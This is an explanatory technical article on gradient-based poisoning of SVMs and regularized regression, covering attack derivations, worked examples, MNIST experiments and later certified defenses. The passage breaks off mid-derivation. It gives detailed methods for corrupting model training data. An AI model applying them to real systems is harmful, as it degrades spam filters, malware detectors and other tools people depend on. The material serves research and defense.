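# Gradient-based poisoning of support vector machines, regression and feature selection

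## Linear models, poisoned training data and the attacker's gradient

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds a small number of bad examples to a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model makes more errors on ordinary inputs. Any system that learns from data supplied by outsiders is vulnerable. Spam filters retrain on the mail that users receive, some of which spammers wrote. Developers of malware detectors collect samples from honeypots, which are machines deliberately left vulnerable to infection, and from public scanning services such as VirusTotal, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit files.

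The simplest poisoning attack is a label flip, in which the attacker copies a genuine example, gives it the wrong label and adds the copy to the training set. A more careful attacker also chooses the example's features, the numbers that describe it. For support vector machines (SVMs), ridge regression, LASSO and some related models, the attacker can use calculus to compute how the trained model would change if one inserted example's features changed slightly, and then change them in the direction that does the most harm. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) derived this method for SVMs, and attacks on feature selection and regression followed.

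### Training as loss plus penalty

A linear model multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant, the bias: $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. In regression the output is itself the prediction, say a house price. In two-class classification, with labels $-1$ and $+1$, the sign of the output decides the class. Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

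The first term is the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples. The second is a penalty $\Omega$ on large weights, scaled by the regularization strength $\lambda$.

SVMs use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. For an example with label $+1$, an output of 3 gives a loss of 0, an output of 0.4 gives 0.6, and an output of $-1$, on the wrong side of the decision boundary, gives 2. The standard SVM adds a squared penalty on the weights. The usual formulation multiplies the loss by a constant $C$ instead of multiplying the penalty by $\lambda$, so a large $C$ means weak regularization.

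Regression uses the squared loss, $(f(x)-y)^2$, whose average is the mean squared error (MSE). Some authors put a factor of ½ in front, which only rescales $\lambda$. With no penalty this is ordinary least squares. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, study three penalized versions:

- Ridge regression has $\Omega(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$. It shrinks all the weights but seldom makes any of them exactly zero.
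- LASSO has $\Omega(w) = \sum_j |w_j|$. It drives many weights to exactly zero, so it also selects features.
- The elastic net mixes the two, with a share $\rho$ of the LASSO penalty and $1-\rho$ of the ridge penalty.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants a bad model but does not do the training. The learner does, and the learner minimizes its own loss on whatever data it has, poison included. The attacker therefore has to choose points while anticipating the learner's response, which gives an optimization problem with another one inside it:

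$$\max_{D_p}\; A = L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

$D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the set of poisoning points, and $D_{\text{val}}$ is a clean validation set on which the attacker measures the harm. From here on, $w$ stands for all the trained parameters, including the bias. This structure is usually called a bilevel problem, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still presents it in much the same form.

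The attacker's objective $A$ is normally a loss rather than a count of mistakes, because a count has no useful gradient. It stays constant as a poisoning point moves, then jumps when a validation example crosses the decision boundary. Against SVMs, Biggio and colleagues used the hinge loss on the validation set. Xiao and colleagues used the learner's own penalized loss on the clean training examples, excluding the poisoning points, so the attacker needed no separate validation data.

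How to interpret any result depends on three assumptions about the attacker, one of which is the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to raise errors overall until the system is useless commits an availability violation, whereas one who wants to cause particular errors while everything else keeps working commits an integrity violation. Most of the work on convex models concerns availability.

The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. This is rarely realistic, but researchers assume it to estimate the worst case. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the algorithm but has only surrogate data from a similar source. They train a surrogate model on that data, tune the poisoning points against that model, and add the points to the real training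 set. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a further case, in which the attacker has the data but must guess at the learning algorithm.

Papers on poisoning use "black-box" in different senses, which can mislead readers. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks, but its black-box attacker lacks only the training set and the trained parameters. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for an attacker who knows nothing about the target model but may be able to query it.

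Finally, the attacker may insert at most $p$ points, and each must stay inside a feasible box, often 0 to 1 for every feature. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker choose a poisoning point's label at the start, but the label then stays fixed. In some settings the attacker can't choose the label directly. Xiao and colleagues point out that when anti-virus software labels the samples from a honeypot, the attacker has to build a file that the software will label as desired.

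Papers report the amount of poison either as the injection ratio, $p/n$, or as the poisoning rate, $p/(n+p)$, where $p$ is the number of poisoned points and $n$ the number of clean ones. If an attacker adds 25 points to 100 clean ones, the injection ratio is 25% and the poisoning rate is 20%. The two figures are nearly equal at one or two percent, but at higher levels, mixing them makes comparisons across papers misleading. According to Jagielski and colleagues, researchers have rarely considered poisoning rates above 20%, reasoning that an attacker can control only a small part of, for example, a crowd of contributors or the packets on a network.

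### Differentiating the trained model

Trying out poisoning points by brute force would mean retraining the model for every candidate position, which is hopeless with hundreds of features. The way out depends on convexity. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. All the losses and penalties above are convex in the weights, and so is their sum. A convex function has no false bottoms: wherever its slope is zero, it is at its minimum. The attacker can therefore replace the instruction "train the model" with an equation. For a poisoning point with features $x_c$ and label $y_c$, the trained weights satisfy

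$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, \hat{w}\big) = 0.$$

This is the simplest case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the learner's optimality conditions. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, calls the replacement a "common trick".

Now let the attacker move $x_c$ slightly. The learner retrains, and at the new weights the equation must hold again, so the total change in its left-hand side is zero. That change has two sources. The point has moved, which alters the slope even if the weights stay put, and the weights have moved as well. Write $B$ for the mixed derivative, the rate at which $\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$ changes with $x_c$ at fixed weights, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the weights. Then

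$$B + H\,\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x_c} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}B.$$

The change in the trained weights is minus the inverse second-derivative matrix times the mixed derivative. The chain rule then gives the attack gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_c} A = -B^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w A.$$

Here $\nabla_w A$ is the direction in weight space that reduces clean performance fastest. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the learner's loss curves around its minimum. Where the curvature is high, a single point can shift the weights only a little. If $A$ also depends directly on $x_c$, as it can for SVMs with nonlinear kernels, the gradient has one more term.

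The formula needs an invertible $H$. Ridge regression guarantees this because its penalty adds $\lambda$ to the diagonal entries for the weights. The hinge loss and the LASSO penalty have corners where second derivatives do not exist, so the attacker applies the same argument only to the training points on the margin for the hinge loss, and only to the features with nonzero weights for LASSO. The result holds only while those sets stay the same.

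The attacker starts from some point, often a training point with its label flipped, and trains the model with it. They then compute the gradient, move the point a step along it, return the point to the nearest place in the feasible box if it has left, and retrain. They repeat these steps until the objective no longer rises noticeably. With several poisoning points, the usual method updates one at a time while holding the others fixed, and makes repeated passes over all of them.

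The most computationally demanding step is inverting $H$, which takes time proportional to $k^3$ and memory proportional to $k^2$ for a model with $k$ parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a less demanding method, which solves the linear system $Hv = \nabla_w A$ iteratively and then computes $-B^\top v$ without forming the inverse. Both methods require the learner to have trained to good numerical accuracy, because the derivation assumes a slope of exactly zero. Muñoz-González and colleagues' own method removes this requirement by treating training as a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiating backwards through them, which extends the attack to neural networks. The computation needed for the two-level problem has also led some attackers to replace gradients with the heuristic methods that *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) addresses.

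### One poisoning point and a line through the origin

In an example small enough to check by hand, four clean points have $x = 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 1$ and $y = x$. The learner fits $y = wx$ by least squares, with no bias or penalty, and on the clean data it finds $w = 1$ with zero error. The attacker adds one point with $y_c = 0$ and can choose $x_c$ between 0 and 1. Adding one point to four again gives an injection ratio of 25% and a poisoning rate of 20%.

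The squares of the clean $x$ values sum to 2.5, so the poisoned fit has slope $\hat{w} = 2.5/(2.5 + x_c^2)$, and the MSE on the four clean points is $0.625\,(1-\hat{w})^2$. If the attacker starts at $x_c = 0.5$ by copying a clean point and replacing its $y$ with 0, the slope falls to 0.909 and the clean MSE is 0.0052.

If the learner's loss is half the sum of squared errors, its second derivative with respect to the slope is $H = 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75$. Its mixed derivative with respect to the slope and $x_c$ is $B = (\hat{w}x_c - y_c) + \hat{w}x_c = 0.909$, where $\hat{w}x_c - y_c$ is the error on the poisoning point. So $\partial\hat{w}/\partial x_c = -0.909/2.75 = -0.331$, which means that moving the point to the right flattens the line. The clean MSE changes with the slope at a rate of $-1.25\,(1-\hat{w}) = -0.114$. The attack gradient is the product of these two rates, about 0.038. Because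 it is positive, the attacker moves the point right.

| $x_c$ | Fitted slope | Clean MSE | Attack gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.0052 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.051 | 0.146 |

At $x_c = 1$ the damage is almost ten times that at the starting point, and only the box stops the attack, because the gradient still points outwards. A larger box would allow more damage, so a damage figure means little without the range the attacker was allowed.

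In the top row, $x_c = 0$ puts the poisoning point at $(0, 0)$, which lies on the true line and is fitted perfectly by every line through the origin. The gradient there is zero, so an attacker who starts at that point never moves, although a far better position lies one unit away. At $x_c = 0.05$ the gradient is only about 0.00005, and a stopping rule that requires noticeable improvement would probably end the attack at once. SVMs have similar flat regions, because a training point well on the correct side of the margin has no influence on the solution. Convexity makes the learner's problem easy, but the attacker's objective, as a function of $x_c$, can still have flat regions and many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever peak is nearest.

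### Poisoning before 2012

Earlier attackers designed their poison by hand. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that learns a spam score for each word. They sent it messages containing an entire English dictionary. Training on these as spam raised the score of every ordinary word, so legitimate mail began to look like spam. Adding 101 such messages to 10,000, a poisoning rate of 1%, made the filter no longer worth using. At a rate of 2%, the attack messages contained about seven times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. Nelson and colleagues wrote down an objective, the expected spam score of the next legitimate message, but they needed no gradient to maximize it because SpamBayes scores words independently, so adding another word never weakens the attack. This shortcut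 doesn't work for an SVM or a regression model, whose weights depend on one another.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned a detector of abnormal network traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which normal traffic varies, and raised an alarm at traffic far from them. For a week before flooding a route, the attacker sent erratic junk traffic along it, so that the detector learned to treat such variation as normal. When the junk raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, the share of missed attacks rose from 4% to 24%. A slower version, growing by 5% a week for three weeks, gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection. Many of the same researchers published a defense for this type of detector in *Antidote* (2009).

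The next attacks targeted SVMs, at first by changing only the training labels. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert SVM learning. It also proposed a correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training points, to make the SVM more robust. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) credits Biggio and colleagues with the label-flip attack, in which the attacker chooses which examples to mislabel and leaves their features unchanged.

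## The 2012 attack on support vector machines

In 2012, a year after their paper on label noise, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov turned from manipulating labels to manipulating features. Their attacker adds one point $(x_c, y_c)$ to the training set and moves $x_c$ to raise the validation loss. They call class $y_c$ the attacking class and the other the attacked class. If the attacker inserts a picture of a 7 labeled "1", the 1s are the attacking class and the 7s the attacked class.

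The attacker has perfect knowledge, which Biggio and colleagues concede is "generally, an unrealistic assumption".

### Dual variables and groups of training points

Training an SVM means choosing $w$ and $b$, but the same problem has a second form, called the dual, with one unknown per training point instead of one per feature. The unknowns are the dual variables $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, and the learner solves

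$$\min_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j Q_{ij} - \sum_i \alpha_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_i\alpha_i = 0,\;\; 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

Here $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two points are. For a linear SVM it is the ordinary dot product. The trained model is $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b$, so in the linear case $w = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j x_j$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the weight of training point $j$ in the model, and $C$ is the maximum weight any point can have.

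The derivation also needs a number for how comfortably the model classifies each point:

$$g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1 = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1.$$

It is positive when the point lies on the correct side with room to spare, zero when the point lies exactly on the margin, and negative when the point is too close to the boundary or on the wrong side. When training has finished, the optimality conditions tie $g_i$ to $\alpha_i$ and sort the training points into groups:

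- Reserve points have $g_i > 0$ and $\alpha_i = 0$. Deleting one changes nothing.
- Margin points have $g_i = 0$ and $\alpha_i$ somewhere between 0 and $C$.
- Error points have $g_i < 0$ and $\alpha_i = C$. Some of them are on the correct side of the boundary and merely too near it.

### Keeping the SVM at its optimum

The method for tracking a trained SVM as its data change comes from *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, in which Cauwenberghs and Poggio wanted to add training examples one at a time without retraining from scratch. A new example $c$ starts with $\alpha_c = 0$. If it is a reserve point, the old solution is still correct and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the algorithm gradually raises $\alpha_c$, adjusting the bias and the dual variables of the margin points so that every other training point still satisfies its optimality condition.

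As long as no point changes group, these adjustments are proportional to the change in $\alpha_c$, and a set of linear equations gives the proportions. The algorithm therefore computes how far $\alpha_c$ can rise before some point changes group, raises it by that amount, updates the groups and repeats. It ends when the new example reaches the margin or its dual variable reaches $C$. The result is the exact solution for the enlarged training set. The same procedure can be run in reverse to remove an example. Cauwenberghs and Poggio found the algorithm comparable in speed to ordinary solvers on data sets of up to several thousand points.

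Biggio and colleagues instead hold $\alpha_c$ fixed and vary the features $x_c$. The bias and the dual variables of the margin points still shift in response, in the same way.

### Deriving the gradient

Pick one feature of the attack point and write $\partial$ for the derivative with respect to it. Let the subscript $s$ stand for all the margin points together, so that $Q_{ss}$ is the block of $Q$ that compares them with each other. Every margin point has $g = 0$ before the move and must have $g = 0$ after it. The error points keep $\alpha = C$ and the reserve points keep $\alpha = 0$, so only three things in $g_s$ can change: the dual variables of the margin points, the similarity between those points and the attack point, and the bias. Their effects must cancel, and the dual variables must go on balancing between the classes:

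$$Q_{ss}\,\partial\alpha_s + \alpha_c\,\partial Q_{sc} + y_s\,\partial b = 0, \qquad y_s^\top \partial\alpha_s = 0.$$

With the abbreviations $\upsilon = Q_{ss}^{-1}y_s$ and $\zeta = y_s^\top Q_{ss}^{-1} y_s$, solving the two equations gives

$$\partial b = -\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\,\upsilon^\top \partial Q_{sc}, \qquad \partial\alpha_s = -\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\left(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1} - \upsilon\upsilon^\top\right)\partial Q_{sc}.$$

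This is the SVM's version of the general formula $-H^{-1}B$. For a validation point $k$, the same three changes alter $g_k$, and substituting the two results gives

$$\partial g_k = \alpha_c\left(M_k\,\partial Q_{sc} + \partial Q_{kc}\right), \qquad M_k = -\frac{1}{\zeta}\left(Q_{ks}\left(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1} - \upsilon\upsilon^\top\right) + y_k\upsilon^\top\right).$$

The term with $\partial Q_{kc}$ is the direct effect of moving the attack point, and the term with $M_k$ is how the rest of the SVM changes in response.

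The attacker's objective is the total hinge loss on the validation set, $L = \sum_k \max(0, -g_k)$. Only validation points with negative $g_k$ contribute, and each contributes $-g_k$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\,\alpha_c \sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left(M_k\,\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c}\right).$$

Equation 10 of the 2012 paper is missing a minus sign. As printed, the formula moves the attack point in the direction that lowers the validation loss, which would improve the model. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a book chapter that extends the attack, also omits the sign. The conference version of the 2012 paper also mistakenly omits the factor $\zeta$ in front of $Q_{ss}^{-1}$, which another version includes. The code presumably had the sign right, because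 the errors in the published experiments rise as the attack proceeds.

The derivation holds $\alpha_c$ constant as $x_c$ moves, so the formula is exact only when $\alpha_c$ does not change. This is true if the attack point is an error point, because its dual variable then stays at the cap $C$. If the attack point lies on its own margin, $\alpha_c$ changes as the point moves, and an exact formula would have to treat $\alpha_c$ as another unknown and add a condition that keeps $g_c$ at zero.

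In a linear SVM, the margin points fix the weights $w$ in every direction in which they differ from one another. When the attack point moves in such a direction, the dual variables of the margin points change just enough to cancel the effect on $w$. When it moves perpendicular to all of these directions, $w$ changes by the movement multiplied by $\alpha_c y_c$. In two dimensions, three margin points that do not lie on one line leave no free direction, so the gradient is zero until some point changes group.

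### Tilting a boundary with one point

A very small SVM shows how the formula works and where it fails. It has $C = 1$, positive training points at $(1, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and a negative one at $(-1, 1)$. The validation set is a single positive point at $(0.5, 2)$. The clean SVM is $f(x) = \tfrac{4}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}$, so the validation point lies exactly on the margin and has a loss of 0.

The attacker copies the positive point at $(0.5, 1)$ and labels the copy negative. The retrained SVM is $f(x) = x_1$. The copy and its original are both error points with $\alpha = 1$, while $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are margin points with $\alpha = 0.5$. The validation loss is now 0.5.

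If the attack point moves up, along the second feature, then $Q_{ss}$ is twice the identity matrix, $\upsilon = (0.5, -0.5)$, $\zeta = 1$ and $\partial Q_{sc} = (-1, 1)$, so the formula gives $\partial\alpha_s = 0$ and $\partial b = 1$. For the validation point, $\partial Q_{kc} = -2$, so $\partial g_k = -2 + 1 = -1$ and the loss rises at a rate of 1. Without the minus sign, the attacker would move the point down instead, and the validation loss would be back at 0 when the point was one unit below its starting place.

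Moving the point sideways has no effect, because the two margin points differ in the first feature and their dual variables both rise by half the distance moved, which cancels the change in the weights.

| Height of the attack point | Its dual variable | Weight on the second feature | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flipped copy) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
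| 2.22 | 1 | −1.22 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −0.75 | 1.25 |

Until the attack point reaches a height of about 2.22, its dual variable $\alpha_c$ stays at its maximum and the boundary tilts further with every step. At that height the boundary has tilted so far that the point reaches its own margin. Beyond it, a smaller $\alpha_c$ is enough to satisfy the point's margin constraint, and the damage shrinks. The formula still treats $\alpha_c$ as constant, so at height 3 it gives a slope of +0.375, whereas the true slope is −0.375. An attacker who retrains and checks the loss after every step will notice this and stop.

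### Linear and RBF kernels

Between steps, the gradient depends on the attack point's position only through $\alpha_c$ and the derivatives of the kernel, since $\partial Q_{ic} = y_i y_c\,\partial K(x_i, x_c)$. To attack a different kind of SVM, the attacker swaps in a different derivative. For the linear kernel it is

$$\frac{\partial K(x_i, x_c)}{\partial x_c} = x_i.$$

For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(x_i, x_c) = \exp(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x_i - x_c\rVert^2)$, it is

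$$\frac{\partial K(x_i, x_c)}{\partial x_c} = \gamma\,K(x_i, x_c)\,(x_i - x_c).$$

The 2012 paper also gives the derivative for the polynomial kernel. Its derivatives include an extra factor $t$, the step size, because the paper differentiates with respect to the direction of the step instead of the position. The factor has no effect once the attacker rescales the gradient to length 1.

With a linear kernel, the derivative does not depend on the attack point's position, so the attack point moves in a straight line as long as no point changes group and the same validation points have positive loss. With an RBF kernel, each training point's contribution is weighted by $K(x_i, x_c)$, which falls quickly with distance, so the attack point changes direction as it moves, and nearby training points affect it most.

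An SVM with an RBF kernel behaves like a linear one in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Earlier attacks on such models computed the ideal poisoning point in that space, but most points there correspond to no actual input, so the attacker often had nothing to insert. Biggio and colleagues introduced a way to attack nonlinear SVMs by differentiating with respect to the input itself, so the result is always a point the attacker can insert.

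### Running the attack

The attacker copies an arbitrary point from the attacked class and flips its label. The attacker then follows the usual loop of gradient steps and retraining, except that the incremental procedure updates the SVM after each step and every step has the same small length $t$.

The attack takes small fixed steps because the gradient is valid only until some training point changes group, and Biggio and colleagues had no quick way to find the longest step that avoids this. The usual remedy, a line search, tries several step lengths and keeps the best, but each trial with a long step would require a lot of computation to update the SVM.

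The starting point has to lie well inside the region where its label is wrong. A clone from the attacked class normally does, so it begins as an error point with $\alpha_c = C$. A point that starts too close to the attacking class can drift across its own margin to the side where its label is correct and become a reserve point. Its dual variable $\alpha_c$ is then 0, and because $\alpha_c$ multiplies the whole gradient, the gradient is 0 too. The attack stalls, and the point has no effect on the SVM. In the small example above, a negative point at $(-2, 1)$ would be a reserve point from the start.

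With a linear kernel, the attacker also needs to limit how far the attack point can move. Biggio and colleagues describe the error surface in this case as unbounded and stop the algorithm when the point gets too far from the training data. The loss can't grow forever, because the penalty in the SVM's objective keeps the weights finite however extreme the point is. But the loss may still be rising at the edge of any region the attacker considers plausible.

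### Two clouds of points

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack in two dimensions, where they could check it by brute force. Each class was a round Gaussian cloud with variance 0.6 in each direction, one centered at $(-1.5, 0)$ and the other at $(1.5, 0)$. The training set had 25 points per class and the validation set had 500 per class, with $C = 1$ and, for the RBF kernel, $\gamma = 0.5$. The attacker flipped the label of a random positive point and moved it along the gradient. This one poisoning point made up about 2% of the 51 training points.

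To find the best possible position for the attack point, they also trained a separate SVM for each position on a 10-by-10 square and plotted the resulting hinge loss and classification error. With the linear kernel, they confined the attack point to the square from −4 to 4 in both features, and it ended in a corner. With the RBF kernel, it ended at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to be the position with the highest classification error in the area. The plots of hinge loss and classification error look alike, which supports using hinge loss as a stand-in for classification error.

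The attack did modest damage in this experiment. The plots by Biggio and colleagues cover every position in the square, and their color scales run up to a classification error of about 6% for the linear kernel and 3.5% for the RBF kernel. The clouds are far apart, and the attacker controls only two features of a single point.

### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Biggio and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for a total of 784 features. They trained linear SVMs with $C = 1$ to distinguish two digits, in three pairings: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set had 500, and they measured the final damage on MNIST's separate test images. Adding one attack image to a training set gave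 a poisoning rate of just under 1% (1 of 101 images).

In the runs the paper shows, one image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20% over several hundred small steps. As the attack images changed, the lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the bottom of the 9 grew rounder like that of an 8, and a ring of noise appeared around the 4, making it look a little like a 0.

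The attack begins from a flipped copy, so the starting figure of 2–5% already includes the harm done by the label flip. The whole rise to 15–20% therefore came from changing the pixels, and Biggio and colleagues conclude that the attack does much more damage than random label flips. It did in these runs, but the comparison is uneven. In the 2012 paper, they call the runs "exemplary" without explaining how they chose them. In the 2014 chapter, they explain that they ran the attack five times for each pair of digits, from different starting images, and kept the best result. The baseline was a single random flip. A stricter test would have compared the attack with the most harmful of several flips, or compared the average results of both.

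In a further experiment, the attacker inserted more points of the same class, one after another, until they made up as much as 8% of the training data. Biggio and colleagues averaged the results over many random training and validation sets. The error rose steadily with the share of poison. It also varied a great deal between runs, which they attribute to the small data sets. According to the 2014 chapter, attack points had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data in this experiment for the error to reach 15–20%. With 100 clean images, that means roughly four to six attack images instead of one.

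The gap comes from the restarts, which the repeated runs did not use. An attacker with perfect knowledge can restart the search as often as they like on their own computer before inserting anything, so the best of five runs is a fair estimate of what such an attacker could do with one point, but a poor estimate of what one run of gradient ascent will do. The need for restarts also weakens the claim in the paper's abstract that the method "reliably identifies good local maxima". Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) say in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that attacks based on local optimization often get stuck in bad local optima. Surveys tend to repeat the single-point figure. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, cite the 15–20% as a sign of how vulnerable SVMs are to a single inserted sample.

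The gradient may also be only approximate in the digit experiment. With 101 training images of 784 pixels each, some hyperplane almost certainly separates the images perfectly, whatever their labels. If $C = 1$ is large enough for the SVM to find such a hyperplane, there are no error points, and the attack image lies on its own margin with a dual variable below $C$, which makes the gradient inexact. Biggio and colleagues do not report the dual variables, so it is unclear whether this happened. An inexact gradient would not affect the validity of the measured errors, which come from SVMs trained on the poisoned data, but it is one more reason why a single run might stop short of the best position.

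The error on the validation images was generally higher than on the test images. Biggio and colleagues put this down to the smaller size of the validation set. Part of the gap is probably overfitting, since the attacker tuned the attack image against those 500 validation images.

### Limits and the 2014 extension

Two assumptions limit the attack in practice. The attacker has to control the label of the inserted point, but a spammer doesn't, because the users of a spam filter decide what counts as spam. The attacker also has to turn the optimized features back into a real object. This is trivial for digits, since the features are the pixels. It can be hard for an email or a program, because computing the features takes many steps, some of which can't be reversed. Biggio and colleagues left both problems open.

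The 2014 chapter replaced the halting rule with a feasible box, so a point that reaches the edge can keep moving along it. It also lets the attacker retrain the SVM from scratch at every step if the data set is small enough, which makes the attack easier to program because any SVM solver will work. Biggio and colleagues published their code and data along with the chapter.

They also proposed, but did not test, a defense that replaces the hinge loss with a bounded loss such as the ramp loss. The hinge loss of an error point grows without limit the further the point lies on the wrong side of the margin. A bounded loss levels off, which should limit how much any one point can change the model. However, training is then no longer a convex problem and takes more computation. The chapter leaves the case of an attacker who has only surrogate data to future work.

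### Later use of the attack

Other researchers soon used the attack to test defenses on larger training sets. *Curie* (2016), which proposes a defense for SVMs, used the code library AdversariaLib to generate 25 to 125 poisoning points for a set of 2,500 MNIST images of two digits, an injection ratio of 1% to 5%. SecML, a Python library whose poisoning module Biggio and Ambra Demontis wrote, still offers the SVM attack but computes the gradient from a formula that Demontis and colleagues published in 2019. SecML is a better starting point for reproducing the 2012 results than the equation printed in the original paper.

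In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper its Test of Time award, which goes to a paper from the conference ten years earlier. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning. The committee had 244 papers from the 2012 conference to choose from, according to the University of Liechtenstein, Laskov's employer.

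Recent work on poisoned SVMs has mostly studied other attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) includes a linear SVM on MNIST, as in 2012, but poisons it with label flips and backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) builds a defense from the dual problem of a kernel SVM, against an attacker who changes only labels.

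*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one point can also be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear classifier trained with the regularized hinge loss, whether the learner solves the original problem or the dual. That attacker draws a random direction and needs the model to react only to inputs shifted along it. Biggio and colleagues needed their one point to worsen the classification of ordinary digits, which is much harder to do with 1% of the data.

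The optimality conditions that the 2012 attack used to compute its gradient are also useful for defense. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses them to rewrite the two-level problem for kernel SVMs as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can prove that an answer to such a program is the best possible. If the most harmful poison that the program allows can't change a prediction, the prediction is certified as safe.

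*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses a related technique to compute the optimal attack on several simple models, including a linear SVM. Gradient ascent does not guarantee an optimal attack, but it can handle hundreds of features. The exact method is often intractable on larger problems. One published example is an optimal attack that flips five labels in a toy data set with two features.

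## Poisoning feature selection in LASSO, ridge and the elastic net

People use linear models both to make predictions and to find out which features matter. Three years after the SVM attack, Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of gradient to attack LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, and measured how much a few poisoned examples changed the predictions and the choice of features.

Feature selection means keeping only some of the measurements that describe each example. The developer of a malware detector may start with over a hundred keyword counts per file, and a medical researcher with 20,000 genes per patient. Dropping uninformative measurements reduces computation, often improves accuracy on new data, and makes the model easier to interpret.

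### How weights select features

LASSO selects the features whose weights it does not set to zero. As $\lambda$ grows, more weights become zero. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) illustrates this by plotting each weight against $\lambda$.

Because ridge regression leaves nearly all weights nonzero, a user who wants exactly $k$ features has to rank them by the absolute value of their weights and keep the top $k$. The same ranking works for LASSO and the elastic net, and Xiao and colleagues used it to compare all three methods. The ranking makes sense only if the features are on the same scale, such as 0 to 1.

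To use these regression methods as classifiers, they label the two classes $-1$ and $+1$, fit the labels with the squared loss and take the sign of the output. The squared loss penalizes a correct prediction that overshoots its label. With the factor of ½, an output of 3 for a label of $+1$ has a loss of 2, the same as an output of $-1$, which has the wrong sign. The hinge loss of an SVM is 0 for an output of 3.

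### The attack gradient

The attacker inserts a point $(x_c, y_c)$ and tries to raise the learner's own objective on the $n$ clean examples:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

If the attacker has the real data rather than a surrogate sample, no poisoning point can lower $A$, because the clean model already minimizes it. But a rise in $A$ doesn't necessarily mean more classification errors, since $A$ also includes the penalty and the loss from predictions that overshoot their labels. Xiao and colleagues compared $A$ with the classification error on a data set with two features, where the attack on LASSO ended at a maximum of both.

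Let $N$ be the size of the poisoned training set, $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ the error on training example $i$, and $r$ the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. When training has finished, the optimality conditions are

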